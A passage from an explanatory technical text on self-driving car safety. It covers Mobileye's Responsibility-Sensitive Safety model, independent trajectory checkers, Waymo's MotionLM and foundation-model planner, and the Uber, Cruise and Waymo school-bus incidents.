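Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

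1. During its response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must make a *proper response*. For the first half second, it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

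A similar formula gives a minimum sideways distance. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that has come too close from behind must brake, and one that has drifted towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows these rules. For the simple case of a single lane, the proof goes like this:

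1. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and it can't hit the front car before the gap becomes unsafe.
2. At the moment when the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the worst permitted case.
3. The proper response therefore either restores a safe gap or brings the rear car to a stop without contact.
4. The car may drive on only from a safe gap, so the argument starts again from step 1.

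The program can handle each pair of road users separately. It calculates an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each neighbour, then applies the lowest one. Twenty neighbours need twenty calculations, whereas the number of ways to pass them grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

Intel (2019), which had bought Mobileye, limited the theorem to accidents caused by decisions and assumed that everything else in the vehicle works. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) objects that drivers won't all follow the rules all the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car steers into it, so on roads shared with human drivers they promise only that their car won't cause an accident, which is a much weaker promise to a passenger than that there will be no collisions.

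### A small program that checks a large one

No one can test a neural network with millions of parameters on every possible camera image, and Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* points out that engineers can judge such a black box only by statistics from driving or simulation. But engineers can prove that a formula with six inputs is right and then check that the software calculates it correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, describes the main idea as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a program can check.

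*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how such a check can protect a car with an unverified planner. The planner drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a switch hands control to a simple program that performs the proper response. The planner regains control once the gap is comfortably safe. The proof covers only the switch, the condition and the simple program, so engineers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof. Waymo also uses a separate component to check its planner's trajectories.

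A check like this addresses the failure that Theodoridis and colleagues found, in which driving models detected an obstacle but braked too little. At 40 km/h with a stationary car two seconds ahead, the gap is 22 metres, which is less than the RSS minimum of 24 metres calculated from the values above. A car that kept its speed for half a second and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would stop about a metre before the obstacle. The planner would not have to learn this response, but the car would still have to detect the obstacle.

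The complete model is more complicated than the distance formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 26 definitions to cover junctions, car parks, pedestrians and hidden road users, and the program also needs data on the routes and who has priority on each. Verifying all of this is far more work than verifying one formula, but still easier than verifying a large neural network.

*Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that many systems apply RSS only as an extra check after planning, because building it into the planner is hard. A late check can make driving abrupt because the planner doesn't anticipate it, as happened on the road with DriveIRL-Safe's filter. One remedy is to train the policy with the check in place. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes work that used RSS as a safety mask around reinforcement learning, in both training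 and testing. This is a form of action masking that removes dangerous actions instead of large steering changes.

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a protective program a *shield*. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. These shields don't use RSS, but delay matters to any checker. A car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so an old measurement can make an unsafe gap look safe.

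### Choosing the numbers

Mathematics can't determine how hard the driver in front might brake. The table shows the example at 20 metres per second with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40 m |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 57 m |
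| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |

A developer can therefore almost halve the gap by promising stronger braking, and the car will satisfy the formula either way. The proof no longer applies if the car can't brake as hard as promised, for example on a wet road. It also fails if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula allows for 8. A rear car that kept only the minimum gap and braked only as hard as promised would then need 5 more metres to stop, and would hit the front car at about 23 km/h. It could still avoid the collision if it were able to brake harder.

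In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye says that regulators and standards organisations should help developers set these numbers, and that RSS then assumes the worst case within the agreed limits. This makes the compromise between safety and traffic flow public, which is an advantage over a trade-off hidden in a network's weights. But it doesn't show that the agreed numbers are safe enough.

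Cautious numbers can also make a car impractical. In heavy traffic, other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap, and the car then has to fall back to restore it. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible, but that doesn't help the car make progress. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* describes a risk-aware version of RSS that shortens the safety margins considerably in some situations. The shorter margins give up some of the original guarantee because they depend on an estimate of risk, which can be wrong.

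### When perception is wrong

Mobileye's safety proof assumes that the positions and speeds of everyone nearby are known correctly. If the checker uses the same perception system as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian that the system fails to detect.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independent perception systems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. Each system can make two kinds of dangerous mistake, missing a danger or reporting a false one. If each system makes either kind with probability at most p, the majority does so with probability at most 6cp², where c measures how strongly the systems' errors coincide (c = 1 means no more often than chance). With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. Engineers could then test each system for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for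 a billion.

The saving in data depends almost entirely on c. If one in a hundred errors of one system coincided with an error of another, c would be 1,000 and the limit would rise to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give sensible reasons to expect the systems to fail independently, for example that metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. However, heavy spray or an unusual object could affect several sensors at once. They provide no measurements, and measuring how often two systems fail together requires as much data as the method is meant to save.

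In a later statement, Mobileye describes building two complete systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and laser scanners. It argues that merging the sensors' data makes the ride more comfortable but less safe.

Even with perfect perception, RSS would not check everything. MacSurfer's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* reports that a Mobileye car drove through a red light during a demonstration for Israeli television. RSS limits the car's distance to other road users, and running a red light when nobody is crossing breaks none of those limits, so traffic rules need a separate check.

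### Pedestrians behind parked cars

RSS also needs assumptions about people whom the car can't see. To be able to stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, a car with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared could drive no faster than 26 km/h. Driving that slowly past every parked car would make traffic very slow on many streets.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, and that a hidden pedestrian won't jump out in front of it. Children sometimes do, and although the car must brake once it can detect the child, that may be too late to prevent a collision. Under RSS, the car would not be responsible. *eRSS-RAMP* mentions two studies that applied RSS to limited visibility and weighed safety against practicality.

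The proof also relies on assumptions about how a visible pedestrian will move. The 2017 paper's example assumes that a person standing in a residential street accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then brakes at the same rate. The person then moves only 50 centimetres, so the car has to be able to stop at least that far from where the person stood. This assumption is reasonable for an adult who notices the car, but not for a child running after a ball.

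### When braking is the wrong response

If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind can be far too close to that vehicle, even if it kept a safe gap to the car that swerved. At 30 metres per second, a car needs 45 metres to stop even if it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often leave a smaller gap. RSS lets the following car assume that the driver ahead would have braked properly. If that assumption fails, the following car can hit the stationary vehicle without either being responsible.

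The car must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve into a free lane. It may take one only if the manoeuvre's first movement obeys the basic rules towards everyone else and the other vehicle continues roughly as it is moving now. These conditions help prevent a second accident, but no theorem guarantees that such a manoeuvre exists. Searching for one also brings back part of the planning problem that the checker was meant to avoid.

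Unnecessary braking is also dangerous, because a car that brakes at high speed for a false obstacle can be hit from behind. The majority vote is meant to prevent such braking. In fog, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the affected sensors to make the car slow down early, which makes a later emergency stop less dangerous.

Stopping can also leave a car stuck. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS requires both to brake to a standstill. The one on the wrong side may then back away, but the proper response does not require it to. The stand-off that Sisask and colleagues saw in CARLA, where two cars faced each other and neither moved, would satisfy the theorem.

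### IEEE 2846

RSS reached a wider group of companies through the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Intel brought the model to a new IEEE working group led by Jack Weast, who was in charge of automated vehicle standards at Mobileye. The group's standard, IEEE 2846, was published in April 2022 and amended in 2025. According to IEEE (2022), it defines a minimum set of assumptions about foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models.

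The standard doesn't require anyone to use RSS, which was one of several pieces of research behind it. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast calls the standard technology neutral and says that about 30 members adopted it, with one vote per organisation. The working group addressed the part of RSS that a proof can't settle, which is what a car should assume about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives an example: whether a car should expect them to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only to do what experience makes foreseeable. A car can meet the standard and still have a poor planner, because agreeing on what others might do doesn't ensure that the car responds well.

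### Mobileye's planner in 2026

Mobileye now asks for more than compliance with formal rules. According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the company's engineers require that the car be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers and that it not take unreasonable risks, with the boundary of unreasonable risk made public. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain why a good average isn't enough. A system that always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist may still have an excellent average, because the situation is so rare.

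Their remedy is a program called Meteor, which uses a vision-language model to look for failures that repeat. In one example, the suspected failure is that the perception system overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor collects similar images, tests whether the failure recurs and passes the examples on for training. This addresses the weakness that RSS can't, although Meteor can only find kinds of failure it can describe and illustrate.

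The planner has also changed. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes training it by self-play on real road layouts, using simulated positions and speeds instead of camera images, much as in Gigaflow. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) that the company can reach a billion training hours overnight, about twelve times as much driving as in Gigaflow's entire training. Mobileye plans to run its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, according to *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026).

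Mobileye's system has a fast part that steers, brakes and applies the formal safety rules, and a slow part that interprets unusual scenes. The slow part, which Mobileye calls a vision-language-semantic-action model, advises the planner, for example to avoid overtaking or to let others go first. Unlike Alpamayo, it doesn't produce a trajectory, so a mistake in its reasoning can't directly steer the car.

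Shashua's example is a police officer who blocks a lane and signals drivers to go another way. The fast part will avoid hitting the officer, but the car needs the slow part to interpret the signal. Mobileye says the slow part doesn't affect safety, which is true only of dangers the fast part can recognise. If the officer is directing traffic away from a collapsed section of road that the sensors can't yet detect, safety also depends on interpreting the signal.

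## Waymo's generated trajectories and their independent check

Mobileye's formulas can be used to check a plan from any kind of program. Waymo also keeps checking separate from planning. A neural network generates trajectories for its robotaxis, and a second program checks each one before the car follows it. Waymo has published a lot of research on generating trajectories but has revealed very little about the check.

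### A vocabulary of 169 movements

A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move. In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke describes the resulting trajectories as "sentences in a new language".

Each MotionLM token stands for half a second of a road user's movement. Seff and colleagues divided the distance moved in that time, from −18 to 18 metres both forwards and sideways, into 128 steps of about 28 centimetres. (Eighteen metres in half a second is 130 km/h.) With 128 steps along each axis, there would be 16,384 different movements.

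A car that has just covered 5 metres in half a second will cover roughly 5 metres in the next half second. Each token therefore records only how a movement differs from the previous one, and a token of zero repeats the previous movement. Thirteen values along each of the two axes are then enough, so the vocabulary has 13 × 13 = 169 tokens.

Suppose the thirteen values run from −6 to 6, and a car has been covering 18 steps, or 5.06 metres, every half second. Four tokens can make it slow down and start to move over:

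| Token (forwards, sideways) | Steps moved | Speed | Total forwards | Total sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 18, 0 | 10.1 m/s | 5.1 m | 0 cm |
| (−3, 0) | 15, 0 | 8.4 m/s | 9.3 m | 0 cm |
| (−3, 1) | 12, 1 | 6.8 m/s | 12.7 m | 28 cm |
| (0, 0) | 12, 1 | 6.8 m/s | 16.0 m | 56 cm |

The last token is zero, so the car keeps its new speed and keeps drifting sideways. The largest change, six steps, corresponds to braking at 6.75 metres per second squared. That is enough to predict almost all traffic, but a planner with this vocabulary couldn't brake as hard as a car can on a dry road.

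An eight-second future takes 16 tokens, which allows 169^16, or about 4 × 10^35, sequences. This is nearly the same number as Gigaflow's 12 actions allow in ten seconds. MotionLM builds a sequence one token at a time, without comparing all the possible sequences. At each step it gives each of the 169 tokens a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. Repeating the whole process gives other futures, some passing a van on the left and some on the right, so MotionLM doesn't need to average them. Generating 16 futures for two road users took 20 milliseconds, and generating 256 took 138 milliseconds.

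### Predicting road users together

If a program predicts a turning car and a crossing cyclist separately, the most likely path for each may lead to a collision that neither person would allow. MotionLM reduces the number of such contradictions by generating both futures in step. The probability of road user n's token at step t is

p(a_n,t | A_1, …, A_t−1, S)

where S is the scene and each A contains everyone's tokens at one earlier step. Multiplying these probabilities over all road users and steps gives the probability of the whole future. Within a single step, nobody reacts to anybody else. Seff and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an alert driver generally needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

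When MotionLM generated road users' futures together, the predicted road users overlapped in 2.9 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.0 per cent when it generated them separately. MotionLM ranked first in Waymo's public contest for predicting interactions, with a main score 6 per cent better than the previous best.

The order of the tokens matters when a planner has to predict how others would respond to a plan. In recordings, a car waiting behind another usually moves off because the one in front has already done so. A model given the rear car's whole future in advance can learn to predict that the front car will move whenever the rear car does, so driving into the stationary front car looks safe. MotionLM rules out this mistake by predicting each road user's next move using only what the others have already done.

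Seff and colleagues also tested a version that had access to the whole future. Giving this version the other road user's path improved its main accuracy score by 8.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the normal version. Choosing a model by its prediction score would therefore have favoured the one that is more dangerous to plan with.

MotionLM learns by imitation, so it also has the faults of imitation learning. Vanhoucke shows simulated vehicles getting too close to a pedestrian and to the vehicle ahead. Researchers at Waymo later corrected this with preference training, the technique DriveDPO uses.

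### Scaling up

Seff and colleagues found that a version of MotionLM with 27 million parameters did worse than one with 9 million, because it memorised too much of its 1.1 million training examples. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 541 million examples from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models of a similar design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users.

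Prediction errors fell steadily as the computing budget grew. To use a larger budget well, the number of parameters should grow with the budget to the power of 0.63, and the number of examples with the budget to the power of 0.44. Ten times as much computing then requires about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. The best language model for the same budget would be about 50 times larger. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language does, and that a driving model needs a lot of data because most of it shows cars going straight. Small models are convenient for Waymo because they can run quickly in a car.

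The researchers then retrained the models briefly to plan for one car along a given route, and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 plans and chose the one with the lowest value of

D − α × (P − P_avg)

where D is the plan's average distance from the other plans, P is its progress along the route, P_avg is the average progress of all 128, and α sets how assertive the car is. In the earlier van example, the plans on the left and right are four metres apart. If 80 plans go left and 48 go right, a plan on the left has an average distance of 48 × 4 / 128 = 1.5 metres and one on the right has 2.5 metres, so with equal progress the car goes left. A stray plan through the van would have an average distance of about 2 metres. It loses here, but with an even split it would tie with the others. The formula contains no check for collisions.

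Larger training budgets reduced the number of failed simulations. In several other studies, better scores against recordings did not lead to better driving, but those studies compared planners of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale of one design. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model could therefore fail less often by matching human pace more closely while colliding just as often.

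The gains may also have a limit, because a curve that levels off above zero fits the prediction errors better than one that keeps falling. Some of the remaining error may come from the limited data or the simplified description of the scene, which Waymo could improve. Some may also come from real uncertainty about what people will do, which more computing would not remove.

Waymo could get more data by learning from the drivers around its cars. In a smaller experiment, ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving. All of these observations came from Waymo's own cars, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

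### What Waymo says runs in the car

The models in these two studies receive a map and a list of road users with their positions and speeds, whereas Waymo's cars have to start from sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the Waymo Foundation Model as the centre of the system in the company's commercial fleet.

One part of this model combines camera, laser and radar data into a description of the surroundings, quickly enough for the car to react immediately. Another part, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. A third part, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

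Waymo calls the planner in its cars a generative model but has not specified whether it produces motion tokens. Not every Waymo research model is used on the road. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of EMMA, a Gemini-based model that turns camera images directly into trajectories. Its developers wrote that its poor spatial reasoning and the amount of computing it needed were obstacles to using it in cars.

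The full-size foundation model is also too large for a car. Waymo adapts it into three large *teacher* models: a driver, a simulator and a critic. It then trains a smaller *student* to reproduce each teacher's results, a process called *distillation*. Seff and colleagues had named distillation as future work for MotionLM. Drago Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, said on the podcast Practical AI that the large models can also select training data, since they aren't bound by a car's limits on computing and time.

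The three students work together to improve the driving:

1. The critic searches records of real drives for poor behaviour, such as harsh braking or a traffic violation.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and trains the driver on them.
3. The new version drives in the simulator, where other road users react to it, and the critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version if it passes the company's safety review.

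The driver also learns by reinforcement in the simulator, where the critic helps judge the results. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the critic examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions in simulation. People could not review that much driving, and the critic's work lets engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.

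Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the driver, simulator and critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model tends to mistake a person lying in the road for a bag, the driver may do the same, the simulator may never generate that situation, and the critic may not flag the error. Waymo also collects feedback from riders and local communities, which can reveal faults that all three models miss.

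### An AI-based check with hard limits

The *validation layer* is a separate program in the car that examines every trajectory the planner proposes. According to Waymo's August 2026 post, it checks each one against hard physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

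A check can use both fixed limits and AI. A simple formula gives the sideways acceleration a bend requires, and a neural network could estimate how much the road surface allows. Traffic laws need even more interpretation. A program that rejected every plan to cross a red light would keep the car stopped even when a police officer was waving it through.

Using AI in this way weakens Mobileye's argument for a separate checker, because engineers can't prove a neural network correct and have to test it statistically, as they do the planner. Waymo has not published which decisions depend on formulas and which on networks. The word "hard" may describe only what happens after the layer flags a plan, and the layer can still be wrong about which plans to flag.

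Even so, a learned checker can be useful. Judging one finished trajectory is easier than finding a good one among all those possible, and a checker with different training may detect different faults. If the planner proposes a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one in 100 dangerous plans, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. This calculation assumes that the checker is as good at catching the planner's dangerous plans as it is at catching others. If both systems fail for the same reason, the checker may catch almost none of the planner's dangerous plans.

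### What remains undisclosed

Such shared failures are more likely if the layer lacks its own perception. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the World Decoder's outputs and says that the foundation model's lists of objects and road features help with validation in the car. This suggests that the layer gets at least some of its information from the same model as the planner. It may also process sensor data itself, but Waymo hasn't described this. If the layer relies on the planner's list of objects, it can't protect a pedestrian missing from that list.

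Waymo also hasn't disclosed what the car does after the layer rejects a plan. The car could try the planner's next suggestion, which may have the same fault. It could brake, which is simple but dangerous with a truck close behind, and doesn't help a car already stopped on a railway crossing. Or it could switch to a simpler planner, as in the safety architecture with a verified backup program, but someone would have to show that this planner is safe in the situations where the first one failed.

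The third missing figure is how often the layer intervenes. A low rate could mean that the planner is good or that the layer fails to detect the planner's mistakes. To tell which, Waymo would also have to publish how many rejected plans would have led to a crash in simulation, and how many real crashes followed from approved plans. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall, so the checks in place at the time did not stop every violation of traffic law.

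In *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, Buteau summarises interviews with Waymo's co-chief executive and notes that these checks add safety but don't guarantee that every decision is safe. Waymo's good crash record doesn't show how much the checks contribute, because it reflects the whole system, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where to operate. Waymo could measure their contribution by simulating the same cars with and without the checks, but it hasn't published any results from such a comparison.

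### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Waymo uses the independent check to distinguish itself from developers whose networks turn camera images directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale. He argued that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car's mistakes can't be undone by refreshing the page, as a chatbot's can.

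Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Such networks can be slow and imprecise about where objects are, and they are hard to test. In Waymo's design, engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the first part of the system found them all, without inferring this from how the car drove.

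Waymo also trains its system end to end, so the two sides are closer than these statements suggest. Anguelov points out that whether a system has separate parts is a different question from whether engineers train them together. The two sides still disagree about whether the system must produce intermediate results that people and programs can check, and whether something must check the plan before the car follows it.

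Developers at Tesla and the British company Wayve reply that simplicity is an advantage. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple AI designs with more computing and data have tended to overtake those with more human engineering. Wayve also argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Waymo's scaling study partly supports them, since a simple design kept improving as it grew. But the models in the study received a ready-made list of road users, so it can't show that a network would do as well starting from camera images.

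Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found them inadequate. Its finding deserves some weight because few companies have comparable experience with driverless cars. But Waymo has published neither the test results nor the safety standard that the systems failed to meet, and Axios points out that strict standards would favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo's argument is strongest on testing, where intermediate results have a clear benefit. The failures of present systems can't settle the claim that no single network can be safe enough, because that claim is a prediction about future systems.

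Companies that rely heavily on learned planners may end up with checks of their own. Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could find no details of how it works. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, describes a learned planner that proposes several trajectories at once. A layer called Guardrails then screens them for collisions and other basic faults, and the truck follows the best one that passes. Rejecting one plan therefore usually leaves others to choose from, but PlusAI does not explain what the truck does when none passes.

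## Three failures in choosing what to do: Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's school buses

Developers rarely publish what their cars do when the normal plan stops working. Accident investigators and regulators can demand the data, so their reports often contain more detail. In the three cases below, the cars had detected the person or the bus beforehand and still did the wrong thing.

### Uber: 5.6 seconds in Tempe

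On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her at 63 km/h. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

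| Seconds before impact | Herzberg's class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Standing still and along the next lane in turn | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
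| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to follow its lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's speed that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

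The most damaging rule discarded an object's past positions whenever the software reclassified it. A program needs at least two positions to work out a speed, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no known motion. A person walking at 5 km/h covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. The sensors tracked her the whole time, but the software kept switching between predicting that she would stand still and that she would travel along the next lane.

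The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, which isn't hard braking, would have stopped it in time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or with a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path. Uber called this delay *action suppression*. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

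If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked up to the two limits, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. This design was seriously flawed because the software would never brake hard in an emergency unless the obstacle moved away or a path around it opened up. An emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second at nearly full speed it needed even more.

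When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table gives rough calculations of what other responses could have achieved from there. They are best cases, because real brakes take a moment to build up pressure.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 63 km/h |
| No delay, but both limits | 56 km/h |
| No delay, 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |
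| No delay, 9 m/s² at once, about the most the road allowed | Stops just short of her |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the car had left. The limit on jerk, which engineers often treat as a matter of comfort, had a greater effect here than the delay.

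Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available again and changed its own software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. Uber also allowed the software to brake up to its limit even when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, so its software design and weak supervision of operators each made the other more dangerous.

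This crash is poor evidence against learned planners. The classifier had presumably learned from examples, but engineers had written the rules that led to the fatal crash when the classifications kept changing.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Smart Cities Dive gives the speeds, and Luu, who published notes on the later investigation, describes the same sequence:

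1. The Cruise car hit the woman at 30 km/h and stopped.
2. It then set off towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, reaching a speed of up to 12 km/h.
3. It dragged her about 6 metres.

She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked her before the other driver hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car then failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

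Pulling over is usually a sensible default, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or be hit by another driver. Human drivers should also clear the lane if possible after a scrape with another car. Cruise had already drawn complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles.

The same manoeuvre is terrible when someone is under the car, so even a small chance of this should rule it out. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Cruise's car had tracked a pedestrian just ahead, registered an impact and then failed to locate her, so the chance was far higher than that, even if the car had misjudged the point of impact. Exponent also judged that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox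 Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The published findings are consistent with a hand-written rule that assigned a response to each type of collision. Learned perception may have given the rule the wrong inputs, but nothing suggests that a neural network compared stopping with pulling over and selected pulling over. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision.

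California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Much of the public evidence about the car's decisions comes from work that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led the wider inquiry, has both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The safety engineer Philip Koopman also had to rely on that inquiry and on Exponent's partly redacted analysis for his detailed study of the crash (Koopman, 2024).

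### Waymo: moving off too soon

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm is retracted. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the faulty software widely |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus |
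| 17 October | The federal regulator opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November | The regulator opens a review of the fix |

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the Atlanta incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car came out of a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove along the other side past the extended stop arm.

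Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. When the car was waiting for a school bus, these predictions could cause the software to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

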